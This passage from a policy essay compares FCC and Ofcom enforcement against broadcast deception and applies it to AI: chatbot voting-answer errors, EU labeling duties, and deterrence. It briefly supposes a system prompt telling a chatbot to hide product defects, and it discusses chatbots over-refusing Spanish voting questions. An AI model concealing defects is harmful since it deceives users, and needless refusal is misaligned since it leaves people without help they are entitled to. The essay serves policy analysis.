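In October 1994, "60 Minutes" broadcast "The Ugly Face of Freedom", a report on antisemitism in newly independent Ukraine. Many Ukrainian Americans thought it portrayed all Ukrainians as antisemites. The narrator said that a Ukrainian military division had helped round up Jews in Lviv in 1941, although the division did not exist until 1943. CBS also translated "zhyd", the word the Ukrainian speakers used for a Jew, as "kike". The chief rabbi of Lviv complained that CBS had quoted him out of context.

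Alexander Serafyn, an American of Ukrainian ancestry, asked the FCC not to let CBS acquire the licenses of two stations, or at least to hold a hearing first. He submitted about a dozen pieces of evidence, but the FCC accepted only three as extrinsic: the outtakes of the rabbi's interview, letters from viewers, and CBS's refusal to consult a professor of Ukrainian history who had offered to help. The FCC found that these did not prove an intent to distort and denied the petition without a hearing. CBS submitted no evidence, arguing that any official inquiry into its news violated the freedom of the press.

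In *Serafyn v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the FCC. The agency had asked whether Serafyn had proved distortion, when at that stage he needed only to raise a substantial question about it. The court also told the FCC to weigh the evidence as a whole. The agency had ignored a published remark by Mike Wallace, the program's senior reporter, who said of lying, "You don't like to baldly lie, but I have."

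The ruling departed most from the FCC's position on factual errors. The FCC had held that the inaccuracy of a report is not evidence of intent, but the court found that "an egregious or obvious error may indeed suggest" that a station meant to mislead. Its main example was the translation, because a network would be expected to check so inflammatory a word, and failing to do so could count against it. Errors that take historical research to detect would rarely be evidence of intent.

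The decision was narrow. The court accepted the FCC's view of the rabbi's outtakes, and in a footnote it left the agency free to exclude evidence of inaccuracy for prudential reasons, if it explained itself reasonably. The court did not find that CBS had distorted anything, or that Serafyn had enough evidence for a hearing.

Levi (2000), in *Reporting the Official Truth*, still thought the ruling dangerous. Lili Levi is a law professor who had worked in CBS's legal department in the 1980s, though not on this program. Her main objection was that someone has to decide which errors are obvious, and in a controversial case an agency would be choosing an official version of the truth. Her best example was the translation, because she argued that how to translate the word depends on its cultural context and on the history of the Holocaust. She also objected that the ruling would let officials second-guess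 a reporter's choice of experts, and that it gave weight to letters written after a broadcast, which an organized group can easily produce. She wanted the FCC to abolish the policy.

Her warning about the translation is persuasive, because an alleged error that scholars can dispute at length is a poor basis for inferring a motive. But the ruling changed very little in practice. CBS and its critics settled in 1999, so the FCC never had to rehear the case, and it made no finding of distortion in the next twenty years. In January 2025, FCC staff dismissed a complaint about CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris for lack of evidence of deliberate falsification, though the agency's new leadership reopened it within days. The National Association of Broadcasters was still citing a 1983 decision in which the FCC said it would not infer an intent to distort, a position that is hard to reconcile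 with *Serafyn*.

The court's inference would be unreliable for AI. An obvious error by "60 Minutes" is suspicious because professional journalists checked the script before it aired, but a chatbot can make one without anyone checking its answer or intending the error. The older test would suit AI better. Many companies give a chatbot written instructions, known as a system prompt, which users do not normally see. A system prompt with an instruction to hide a product's defects would be the same sort of evidence as a station manager's memo ordering reporters to slant a story. It would also satisfy the management test if an executive approved it.

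### What so few findings can mean

Eight findings in fifty years could mean that stations rarely distorted the news, that the FCC did not enforce the policy, or that the tests were too narrow to catch the distortion that took place. Only the first could reflect successful deterrence, and even then stations might have behaved well for other reasons.

Good behavior is probably not the whole explanation, because newsrooms would have to have become far more honest around 1982, just as the FCC was changing its attitude toward regulation. Benjamin, in the introduction to an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2026), writes that the agency curtailed or abandoned most of its content regulation from the Reagan years onward. He says it applied the distortion policy "so rarely and weakly as to be toothless". Some of this was deliberate restraint. In 2018, a dozen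 Democratic senators wrote that alleged distortion by Sinclair, a large station owner, affected its fitness to hold licenses. Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, refused to investigate a broadcaster over its news coverage, saying he could hardly think of anything "more chilling of free speech".

Tech Policy Press' *News distortion the new fake news* attributes the lack of news distortion cases to the risk that a court would overturn any finding under the First Amendment. Brendan Carr, the FCC's current chairman, told a Senate committee that the agency had "walked back" from enforcing the public interest standard, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Written testimony to Senate Commerce Committee* (2025).

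The FCC was much more willing to regulate content in the 1970s but still made only about one finding every two years, so weak enforcement explains that period less well. The tests were probably a major reason for the low number, because the evidence they require is usually inside the station and viewers have no power to demand it. Serafyn called this "an impossible burden". Complainants could succeed when an insider talked, as at Star Stations, or when a station admitted it had known a story was false, as in a 1981 case.

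Researchers could better separate these explanations if they could see all of the FCC's complaint files, with the reason for each dismissal. Many plausible complaints that failed only for lack of inside evidence would suggest that the tests were too narrow, while complaints that included such evidence but led to no action would suggest weak enforcement. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the status of complaints, including most of the recent ones it describes, is not public. Raphael's study counted decisions, so it missed complaints that never led to one.

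Even complete files would miss distortions that nobody noticed, and viewers can't easily detect a well-staged scene. To measure those, researchers would have to compare a random sample of news reports with their raw footage and scripts. Where a company owns both licensed stations and unlicensed cable channels, they could also check whether a falsehood that ran on the cable channel was less likely to run on the stations. That comparison would need care, because local stations mostly run local news while cable channels run a great deal of opinion. Interviews with station lawyers could show whether anyone had ever changed a story because of the policy.

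The distortion policy may have affected what stations broadcast even though it was rarely enforced. In the 1980s, the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine had led stations to avoid controversial subjects, even though the agency seldom enforced it and deferred heavily to their judgment. Barrett and colleagues argue that the distortion policy has the same effect. If so, it influenced what stations broadcast without making their news more truthful, because a station worried about complaints can drop a difficult story more easily than it can check one.

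### Dominion's lawsuit and the Philadelphia license

After the 2020 election, the Fox News cable channel aired false claims about Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines. Dominion sued for defamation in Delaware, and the court ruled before trial that the statements were untrue. Fox settled in 2023 for $787.5 million.

The Media and Democracy Project's petition against Fox 29 in Philadelphia (WTXF) relied on the same claims. According to Techdirt's *Group Wants Fox News Philly Broadcast License Yanked For Airing Election Propaganda*, the group argued that the cable business's internal documents showed it put profit "before truth or the national interest". The Cato Institute notes that the FCC left the matter open for more than a year. In January 2025 the FCC renewed the license, holding that the Delaware ruling concerned only the cable channel, a separate entity, and that no evidence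 showed WTXF had broadcast the false statements. Alfred Sikes, the former FCC chairman who supported the challenge to WTXF, later signed the petition to repeal the distortion policy.

This case shows how little the licensing system could reach, because the lies aired on a cable channel, which needs no FCC license. It is not a clean test of the policy, because the challengers never showed that the station had aired the lies.

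The lawsuit had other advantages. Dominion could demand Fox's internal messages, whereas a petitioner at the FCC must already have such evidence when it files. A public figure can win a defamation case by showing reckless disregard for the truth, which is not enough to prove deliberate distortion to the FCC. Dominion also had a financial reason to spend years on the case, unlike a volunteer group.

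Lawsuits leave a different gap because they require a victim whose reputation has suffered and who can afford to sue. Duncan would have had little to sue over in Burden's 1966 newscasts, since by Suhr's account nothing in them was false. A whole nationality ordinarily cannot sue for libel either, and Levi therefore criticizes the distortion policy as a way around the limits courts have placed on defamation claims.

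Lawsuits can't reach much AI deception. A company whose products appear in a fabricated video can sue if it can find the maker, but nobody in particular can sue over a fabricated video of a flood. A licensing rule would add most when there is no particular victim or the maker is anonymous, but only if the regulator could get the evidence. The FCC largely waited for outsiders to supply it. An AI license could instead require companies to keep system prompts and records of what their tools generated, and to hand them over on request, much as Ofcom requires its licensees to keep recordings of what they air.

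## Choosing what to forbid: falsehood or missing labels

A regulator that struggles to get evidence can choose a rule that needs less of it. The hoax rule and the news distortion policy both forbid falsehood, so the FCC cannot act under either until it decides that a report was false and that someone at the station knew. A bright-line rule instead forbids an act that anyone can recognize, or requires a disclosure that is either there or missing, so nobody has to judge whether the broadcast was true. The FCC has collected millions of dollars from American broadcasters under each of two such rules, a ban on false emergency alert tones and a duty to name sponsors, but by the end of 2020 it had not fined anyone under the hoax rule.

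### The ban on false alert tones

The Emergency Alert System carries warnings of hurricanes, wildfires and child abductions over radio, television, cable and satellite. An alert opens with bursts of coded data, followed by an attention signal made of simultaneous tones at 853 and 960 hertz. A 1994 FCC rule bars anyone from transmitting the codes or the signal, or a recording or imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorized test or certain public service announcements. Other laws already covered false distress signals and hoaxes, but the agency thought a ban on the tones themselves was necessary. It worries that people who hear the tones in commercials will learn to ignore them, and that the codes will set off other stations' equipment.

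In a January 2023 notice, the FCC repeated that the ban has no exception for "dramatic" uses and applies whether or not a station intends to deceive. A violation must be "willful", but under the statute a station acts willfully if it means to do the act, even if it does not mean to break the law. An imitation counts if an average listener could reasonably mistake it for the real signal, but sirens and bells do not count.

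The best-known case began on October 24, 2014, when WSIX-FM in Nashville aired "The Bobby Bones Show", which dozens of other stations also carried. The host was commenting on an alert test that had interrupted a World Series game. The show played a recording of the nationwide test of November 2011, which contained the code reserved for a message from the President. Alert equipment relays that code automatically. According to the FCC's *Order* (2015), some equipment did not check the date in the code and passed the message on, so false alerts spread through several states.

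iHeart, the station's owner, itself reported the incident to the FCC. In May 2015 it admitted the violation and agreed to pay $1 million and follow a three-year compliance plan. The plan required it to try to delete the tones from its playback systems, set its equipment to check dates, and report any new violation within 15 days. The incident did not endanger the licenses of iHeart's 859 radio stations. The FCC's staff promised not to count it against the company's fitness to hold licenses unless new evidence emerged.

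The WSIX penalty was one of five actions over the tones in six months, totaling nearly $2.5 million, according to an FCC press release (2015). The largest, in January 2015, was a $1.4 million fine against Viacom and ESPN for running advertisements for the film *Olympus Has Fallen* that contained the tones. The smaller ones included $46,000 from Pathfinder Communications, also over an advertisement, and $20,000 from Univision. ABC later paid $395,000 over an October 2018 episode of "Jimmy Kimmel Live", according to TVNewsCheck. The January 2023 notice proposed fining Fox $504,000 for a comic football promotion that contained about three seconds of the signal, which Fox had taken from a YouTube video. Members of Fox's production team reviewed the segment before it aired and suggested no changes.

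Such a rule inevitably covers some harmless broadcasts. CBS used an alert tone in an episode of the sitcom "Young Sheldon" and argued that no reasonable viewer would panic, because the public can tell fiction from reality. That would have been a strong defense under the hoax rule, but it was irrelevant under the tone ban, and CBS paid a penalty.

### The duty to name sponsors

The duty to identify sponsors goes back to the Radio Act of 1927. A station that receives money or anything else of value for airing material must announce, when the material airs, that it is paid for and by whom. The FCC's *The Policy and Regulatory Landscape* gives the principle as "listeners are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded". Stations may air as much paid material as they like. One announcement per program is enough if it lasts long enough for an average viewer to read or hear.

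The duty extends beyond the station's managers. Employees who accept payment for getting something on air must tell management, and stations must make reasonable efforts to find out about such payments. In 2007 the FCC's staff cited the commentator Armstrong Williams because he had not told the stations airing his program that the U.S. Department of Education had paid him to praise the No Child Left Behind law. The staff concluded that the stations had broken no rule.

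For years the penalties were small. The base fine was $4,000 per violation, and the FCC proposed that amount against each of two stations for airing video news releases, which are clips that companies produce to look like news reports. One release came from General Motors and the other from the maker of a cold remedy. In 2007 the FCC proposed $40,000 against Sonshine Family Television, a Pennsylvania station owner, for airing five paid episodes without disclosing the payment.

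The Sinclair case was much bigger. In April 2016 the FCC received an anonymous complaint that Sinclair, one of the largest station owners, was passing off paid stories about the Huntsman Cancer Institute as news. Davis & Gilbert's *FCC Proposes Fine Against Sinclair* (2018) reports that investigators found an agreement between Sinclair and the institute's foundation to promote the institute and the foundation. Sinclair's Salt Lake City station made segments that resembled local news reports and also made 30-minute programs. These aired more than 1,700 times in 2016 on 64 Sinclair stations and 13 stations owned by others, according to NBC Washington's *FCC Proposes $13.4M Fine for TV Station Owner Sinclair*. Sinclair apparently did not tell the other owners that the segments were paid.

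In December 2017 the FCC proposed fining Sinclair $13,376,200 for 1,723 violations. The base fine was $6,892,000, which the agency roughly doubled because of the gravity of the conduct and Sinclair's record of breaking other rules. The two Democratic commissioners dissented because they thought the fine was too small, according to Next TV's *FCC Proposes $13M Sinclair Fine Over Paid Programming*. Sinclair (2017) blamed "simple human error" and said that no viewer had suffered harm, but neither point is a defense under a sponsorship rule.

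Sinclair settled in 2020 for $48 million, a record for the FCC, and admitted the sponsorship violations. The payment also closed two investigations into other matters, and Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree* attributes only $13 million to sponsorship. Some critics had wanted the FCC to revoke Sinclair's licenses. Ajit Pai, the chairman, refused, saying "the First Amendment still applies around here", as quoted in Radio & Television Business Report's *Sinclair Agrees to Record-Setting $48 Million FCC Consent Decree*.

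### Why these rules led to more fines

In a tone case, the recording is usually enough to prove the violation. Fox admitted what it had aired, and the FCC did not need to find out what the producers intended or whether anyone panicked. In the KROQ case, by contrast, detectives spent ten months investigating a fake murder confession before anyone established that it was a hoax.

Sponsorship cases are harder because the payment does not appear on the tape, though proving a contract is still easier than proving what someone knew or intended. The FCC often needs written evidence of the deal, which it described in a report as "hard to come by". That may be why the agency brought several small cases and one very large one, which started with a tip.

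Bright-line rules are also safer for the regulator. A few months after proposing the 2017 fine against Sinclair, Chairman Pai refused to investigate a complaint by Democratic senators that the company was distorting the news. To justify the fine, the FCC only had to show that Sinclair took money for the Huntsman segments and did not disclose it, but acting on the complaint would have required the agency to judge the politics of Sinclair's newscasts.

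Frequent fines do not prove that a rule deters anyone. Producers of promotions may be more tempted to use alert tones, which grab attention, than disc jockeys are to invent disasters. Some violators also repeat the offense. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* describes a cable sports network that aired under two seconds of the tone six times in October 2023, although the FCC had fined it before under the same rule. The agency proposed a fine of $146,976, the legal maximum for six violations, instead of the base fine of $48,000.

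The tone ban also provides little support for licensing. Its text applies to any "person", and the FCC has used it against cable networks that need no broadcasting license. When the FCC enforced it against iHeart, a large licensee, the agency agreed in advance not to act against the company's licenses. A legislature could therefore copy the tone ban for AI as an ordinary law with fines.

### Why a knowledge test fits a chatbot badly

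A hoax rule for chatbots would forbid a company from giving answers it knows are false. Voting information is a good test because the facts are clear and a wrong date can keep someone from voting.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), by Gardner and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, reports on tests of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner founded the nonprofit, which commissioned the research. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them word for word about 63 close races in the 2026 midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The error rate on these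 questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

Accuracy depended more on which chatbot a voter used than on what the voter asked. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. Across all the questions, including those about candidates, 5.1 percent of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained a clear error or a misleading claim. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites an earlier study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Because that figure includes incomplete answers, comparing it with these error rates does not show that accuracy improved by October.

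Under a knowledge test, probably none of these answers would be a violation. No employee read them before they went out, and no employee wanted a voter to turn up on the wrong day. The companies may have known that their products make mistakes at a certain rate, but the hoax rule requires knowledge that a particular report is false. The FCC counts employees' knowledge as the station's, but doing the same here would not show that the companies knew a particular answer was false.

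A rule that punished only knowing falsehoods would also reward companies for not checking their content. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested its models before the midterms with more than 600 versions of election questions, according to its *Election safeguards update*. One Claude model searched the web for 92 percent of them and another for 95 percent. Those figures measure how often the models looked for current information, not how often their answers were right. A company that did measure accuracy would create evidence against itself, which a rival could avoid by never checking.

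Bright-line rules would work better. A license could require companies to test their answers to voting questions before each election, publish the error rates, and correct a specific mistake within a day or two of an election office reporting it. The regulator could check each of these duties without having to determine what anyone knew or intended. Once a mistake was reported, the company would know about it, so even a rule against knowing falsehoods could apply if the company failed to act.

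A rule that punished every wrong answer would make refusing to answer the safest course. Refusals are already a problem for Spanish speakers. The nonprofit found that 32 percent of its voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

Labels would do nothing about these mistakes. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT already knows that a machine will answer it, and labeling the answer as AI-generated does not correct a wrong deadline. Labels are useful when people mistake AI content for a real recording or a human being's work.

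### Labeling duties in force

The European Union has the most developed labeling law for AI content among Western governments, and several Asian countries have their own. The main provision is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The Act calls a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name a "provider," and an organization or person who uses one professionally a "deployer." Google is the provider of its video generator, and an advertising agency that uses it to make a commercial is a deployer.

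Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For a clearly artistic, satirical or fictional work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

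The marking duty has applied to new systems since August 2 and to systems already on the market since December 2, 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that a ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on December 2. Nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August 2, although the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

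To help companies comply, the Commission published a code of practice on June 10, 2026 and guidelines on July 20. The code is voluntary and asks providers to use several layers of marking, since a single layer is easier to lose. Signing is useful because many national authorities will enforce Article 50 and may interpret it differently, and Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Fines reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and they apply to American companies whose output reaches users in the EU. Article 50 doesn't require companies to hold a license, so authorities can't penalize them by revoking one.

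In the United States, labeling law comes mostly from the states. California's AI Transparency Act (2024) requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video and to offer a free public detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's, and requires large platforms to show users the embedded information starting in 2027.

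More than half the states have also passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Like the FCC's rules, some target falsehood and others missing labels. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, so prosecutors must prove that intent. Washington State's 2023 law lets a candidate sue over manipulated media in a campaign advertisement, but a clear disclosure is a defense.

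In July 2024 the FCC proposed a federal labeling rule for political advertisements. Stations would have had to ask everyone buying time for one whether it contained AI-generated content and, if so, announce this on air and record it in their public files. Cable and satellite companies would have had the same duty, but the proposal did not cover online advertisements. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Brendan Carr, who became chairman in January 2025. The FCC did not adopt the rule before the November 2024 election and has not adopted it since.

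The FCC chose disclosure partly because it had few other options. Section 315 of the Communications Act gives a station "no power of censorship" over a candidate's own use of its airwaves, and commercial stations must give candidates for federal office reasonable access. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that people could not sue a station for defamation over a candidate's speech, because the station had no right to cut it. If a candidate's advertisement includes a fabricated recording of an opponent, the station has to run it unedited, so the FCC cannot use the license to keep it off the air. Stations can refuse advertisements from outside groups, so the license gives the FCC some influence over those. A labeling rule would cover both kinds of advertisement, as long as buyers answered honestly when the station asked about AI content.

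### One fake explosion under both rules

Suppose a man uses an AI video generator to make a shaky clip of an explosion at a real chemical plant outside his city. He posts it on a large video platform with the caption "happening now". Families flee, emergency lines jam, and the fire department sends a dozen engines to an undamaged plant.

He would clearly be guilty under a rule modeled on the broadcast hoax rule, because he knowingly reported a catastrophe that had not happened, he could foresee the harm, and the harm followed at once. But he holds no license, and the companies that do would not be guilty, because the generator's maker did not know what he would do with the clip and the platform did not know it was fake.

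The clip is a deepfake under Article 50, because the EU guidelines' definition includes places and events as well as people, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The generator's maker must have put a machine-readable mark in it. The man probably has no duty to label it, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. If the mark is there, everyone has obeyed the law, but the engines still go out. The mark helps only if the man has not removed it and the platform reads it and warns viewers before they run. OpenAI concedes that its marks can be removed, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

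Small changes to the story reverse the results.

| Change to the story | Hoax-style rule | Labeling rule |
|---|---|---|
| The fire department tells the platform that the clip is fake, and the platform leaves it up | Covers the platform, which now knows | Adds nothing |
| The generator's maker left out the mark | Does not cover the company | Covers the company |
| Only 40 people see the clip and nobody reacts | Covers nobody, because there is no harm | Unchanged |
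| The man posts genuine footage of an old explosion under the same caption | Covers the man | Covers nobody, because no AI was involved |
| A chemical company makes the clip for a safety campaign and publishes it without a label | Covers nobody, because there was no false report | Covers the company |

The most serious gap in the labeling rule is old footage with a false caption, since anyone can write such a caption without AI. Labeling can even make this deception more effective if people come to assume that a video without a label is true.

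A regulator can use a license to punish only its holder, so the conditions should cover what the holder itself does. The generator's maker should have to mark its output. It could also be required to refuse to produce certain recognizable things, such as emergency alert tones or a real news channel's logo on footage of a disaster. A regulator can check both by typing in requests and examining the results, which is much easier than waiting for a radio station to misbehave. The platform should have to read the marks, show them to viewers, and act quickly once a fire department or election office reports a fake. The man falls under criminal law, which can be enforced against him only if the police can identify him.

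## Setting penalties against the chance of being caught

A company that has to mark its output, or correct a wrong voting deadline within a day, can compare the cost of obeying with the penalty for breaking the rule, and will also consider how likely the penalty is. A legislature can set the size of a penalty more easily than its likelihood.

The FCC has five main sanctions. The mildest is a warning letter, such as the admonitions the FCC sent to four stations over hoaxes. A fine leaves the station's license alone. A short renewal puts the station up for review again after one or two years instead of eight. A refusal to renew closes the station when its license runs out, and a revocation closes it before then.

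Ofcom has a similar range of penalties, and it can also make a broadcaster air a summary of the findings against it. It very rarely uses the most severe penalty, revoking a licence. It had done so only three times, according to *RT's Broadcast Violations*, which disinformation researchers at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab wrote before Ofcom fined the Russian channel RT in 2019.

### Why a severe penalty can deter less than a mild one

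The expected penalty is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a station planning a hoax faces a 1 in 4 chance of a $25,000 fine. The expected penalty is $6,250. Suppose instead that the only sanction is the loss of a license worth $50 million, and that the regulator imposes it in 1 case out of 10,000. The expected penalty is then $5,000. The license is worth 2,000 times as much as the fine, but the threat of losing it deters less. A hoax that brought in $5,500 of extra advertising would be profitable on average under the threat to the license, but not under the fine.

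A violation is punished only if someone notices it, the regulator proves it, and the regulator is willing to impose the penalty, so the chance of punishment is the product of these three chances. If half of all hoaxes are noticed and half of those are proven, a regulator that fines every proven offender punishes 1 hoax in 4, while one that revokes the license of 1 proven offender in 2,500 punishes 1 hoax in 10,000.

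Regulators are reluctant to revoke a license because the penalty is so severe. Closing a station also hurts its listeners and employees, and the licensee will fight revocation much harder than a fine. KIKX stayed on the air for more than eight years after its fake kidnapping. In its *Notice of a Decision Under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, which explains why it revoked RT's licenses, Ofcom called revocation "a major interference with freedom of expression" and said the threshold was therefore high. If a legislature responds to weak deterrence by making the maximum penalty harsher, the regulator may only become more reluctant to use it.

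The formula assumes that managers know the odds and care only about the average loss. An owner whose whole wealth is one station may fear a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin far more than a $5,000 bill, so the FCC's warning to WSKQ about revocation may have mattered more than the formula implies. The formula overstates deterrence for a shell company with $10,000 in the bank, which cannot lose more than that whether the fine is $25,000 or $50 million.

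### Britain's rigged phone-in contests

Britain shows what happens when a regulator does use large fines against deception. Viewers of many British programs could enter contests or vote by phone or text, at premium rates that earned money for the broadcaster. In 2007 the press reported that broadcasters were mishandling the entries.

GMTV, a breakfast broadcaster, was one of the worst offenders. Ofcom (2007) found that over nearly four years it had regularly picked its finalists before the lines closed, so people went on paying to enter contests they could not win. Ofcom fined it £2 million and made it air the findings three times. The Independent reported that this was Ofcom's highest fine at that point, though its predecessor had fined Carlton TV the same amount in 1998 over a faked documentary, *The Connection*.

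In May 2008, Ofcom (2008) announced four more fines against companies in the ITV group, which add up to £5.675 million.

| Program | What the company did | When | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant & Dec's Saturday Night Takeaway | Picked finalists early, and for where they lived or how they would come across on air | January 2003 to October 2006 | £3,000,000 |
| Ant & Dec's Gameshow Marathon | Picked winners for their suitability to be on screen | September to October 2005 | £1,200,000 |
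| Soapstar Superstar | Closed a vote early and overrode viewers' song choices about eight times | January 2007 | £1,200,000 |
| Various programs on ITV2+1 | Repeated interactive shows without saying that the lines had closed | December 2006 to October 2007 | £275,000 |

Channel 4 paid £1.5 million and the BBC £400,000, according to Marketing Week's *Ofcom hits BBC with 400,000 fine*. The BBC's total included £115,000 for a radio show on 6 Music whose staff had faked contest winners on up to 17 occasions, as Ofcom found in *Consideration of sanctions against The British Broadcasting Corporation*. GCap Media paid £1.11 million over a 2007 contest on 30 local radio stations. Its staff had deliberately put callers with wrong answers on air to prolong the contest, according to 5RB's *Secret Sound competition costs GCAP £1.11million*. The fines Ofcom collected rose from £0.4 million to £4.2 million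 in a single year. In its *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Account*, Ofcom attributes the increase to the phone-in cases.

These fines were far below the legal maximum. RTÉ's *Record fine for ITV over phone-in scandals* reported that ITV could have been fined up to £70 million, or 5 percent of its commercial revenue. It also reported that GMTV had charged viewers up to £40 million, 20 times its fine, for entries that could not win.

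A fine can deter even if it is smaller than what viewers lost. GMTV would have earned much of that £40 million from honest contests too. By picking finalists early, it probably gained convenience, since the producer of a live show wants the winner on the line in good time. A £2 million fine far outweighs a few minutes' convenience, but it deters only producers who expect to pay it, and GMTV's producers evidently did not during the four years when it was rigging its contests.

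### How the rigging came to light

The chance of being caught was low because viewers could not tell from a broadcast whether a winner had been drawn fairly. Ofcom began investigating GMTV after an episode of the BBC program *Panorama*. The GCap case started with a whistleblower. ITV hired auditors from Deloitte, who reported on its national programs in October 2007, and the BBC found many of its own cases by searching its past output. In one of them, the children's program *Blue Peter* had asked viewers to name a kitten. Ofcom (2008) records that "Cookie" won with 8,910 votes but the program announced "Socks", which had 5,210.

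Some offenders avoided fines because records were poor. ITV's regional programs had also run premium-rate contests, and staff remembered picking winners inconsistently, in some cases flipping a coin to decide whether to draw from the phone entries or the texts. ITV told Ofcom it had no central records and could supply very little data. Ofcom thought the practices probably broke its rules, but it could not substantiate them, so it imposed no fine.

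Ofcom then changed the licenses. An inquiry it had commissioned in March 2007, led by Richard Ayre, found that many broadcasters did not understand their duties to people who paid to take part. In *Participation TV Part 1* (2008), Ofcom made television licensees responsible for everything that happened to a viewer's call, text or email, including what their contractors did with it. Any licensee that ran a premium-rate vote or contest also had to hire an independent third party to verify its systems.

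Ofcom's reason was that weaknesses in these systems were "not otherwise easily detected in practice". It put the duty in the license because a license can require an audit, which a code of practice cannot. It let each broadcaster design its own verification and required reports only on request, but it planned spot checks for the first 12 to 18 months. Some broadcasters called this too burdensome. Ofcom replied that a broadcaster unwilling to oversee these services should not use them.

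In the terms of the formula, the fines raised the size of the penalty and the audits raised the chance of being caught.

### Whether the rigging stopped

Deliberate rigging seems largely to have stopped. Ofcom looked into complaints about seven BBC audience votes held between December 2007 and September 2008 and found no breach in any. Some fines came later, but for older conduct. *Broadcaster Fined for Compliance Failure in Awards Programme* (Prosser, 2009) describes a fine on Channel TV over the *British Comedy Awards* of 2004 and 2005.

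The fines do not fully explain the changes broadcasters made. The BBC suspended every contest in 2007, long before it paid the £400,000, and ran fewer of them when it started again in January 2008. ITV closed its quiz channel, ITV Play, in December 2007 and gave up premium-rate contests in its regional programs. The scandal in the press may have been enough to cause these changes, though the broadcasters also knew by then that Ofcom was prepared to fine them millions. Not every channel changed at once, and ITV2+1 was still running repeats without the "lines closed" caption in October 2007.

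The audits have continued since the scandal. GB News' *Premium Rate Service* notice, for instance, names the company that verified the channel's contests for the year to December 2024. Audits catch some errors and miss others, as ITV's case shows. According to Ofcom's *Broadcast competitions* (2020), the third party that checked ITV's contests for 2019 noticed that the number of postal entries received for one contest did not match the number in the draw. ITV searched its records back to 2014, found five more such contests out of 712, and reported itself to Ofcom. In all, 41,252 people had entered by post without any chance of winning, because staff had copied a figure from the wrong cell of a spreadsheet.

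Ofcom accepted that this was human error but still found ITV in breach of its rules and its license conditions. Without the audit, probably nobody would have noticed. But three of the six contests dated from 2016 to 2018, and the checks in those years had missed the errors. ITV's system called for one employee to check another's work, but staff did not always do this or record that they had. ITV also deleted the details of postal entrants after six months, so in five of the six contests it could not identify the people it had treated unfairly.

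### The end of RT's and CGTN's licenses

Ofcom's dealings with two foreign state broadcasters ended in the loss of their licenses. One was RT, the Russian state's English-language news channel. Ofcom recorded 15 breaches of its code by RT between 2012 and 2017, including eight breaches of the rules on impartiality and accuracy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It then found that seven RT programs from April and May 2018 had broken the impartiality rules, which require broadcasters to give due weight to other views on major controversies and not to misrepresent facts. Ofcom fined RT £200,000 for these breaches in July 2019 and ordered it to broadcast the findings. The High Court rejected RT's challenge.

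In March 2022, RT told Ofcom that its record over the past four years had been "completely clean". If so, the fine may have worked for a while. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Ofcom opened 29 investigations into programs that RT had broadcast on three days, and it later found all 29 in breach. By then a new Russian law threatened up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false" information about the armed forces, and the authorities reportedly counted calling the conflict a war as false. That was a much larger penalty than any fine Ofcom was likely to impose.

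Ofcom (2022) revoked RT's licenses on March 18, 2022, because it decided that the license holder, ANO TV Novosti, was not "fit and proper". It had told the channel ten days earlier that it was considering this. Ofcom pointed to the Russian state's funding of RT, the invasion, the earlier fine and the number of new investigations, and said that the new law appeared to make it impossible for RT to report impartially. None of the 29 investigations had finished. RT had already been off the air in Britain since March 2 because of European Union sanctions, so the effect of the revocation was to stop it from coming back, which Ofcom said could otherwise happen at any time.

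Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, revoked the license of CGTN, the Chinese state's international news channel, on February 4, 2021. British law requires a licensee to control its own programs and bars political bodies from controlling a licensee. Ofcom found that the license holder, Star China Media Limited, had no editorial responsibility for what CGTN broadcast. It also said that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled the channel, according to DW's *UK revokes license of China's CGTN broadcaster* (2021).

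Ofcom fined CGTN for the content of its programs a month after the channel had lost its license. The fines were £125,000 for serious breaches of the impartiality rules in five programs from 2019, and £100,000 for unfair treatment and invasion of privacy in two broadcasts from 2013 and 2014. A penalty imposed more than six years after a broadcast does little to influence later ones.

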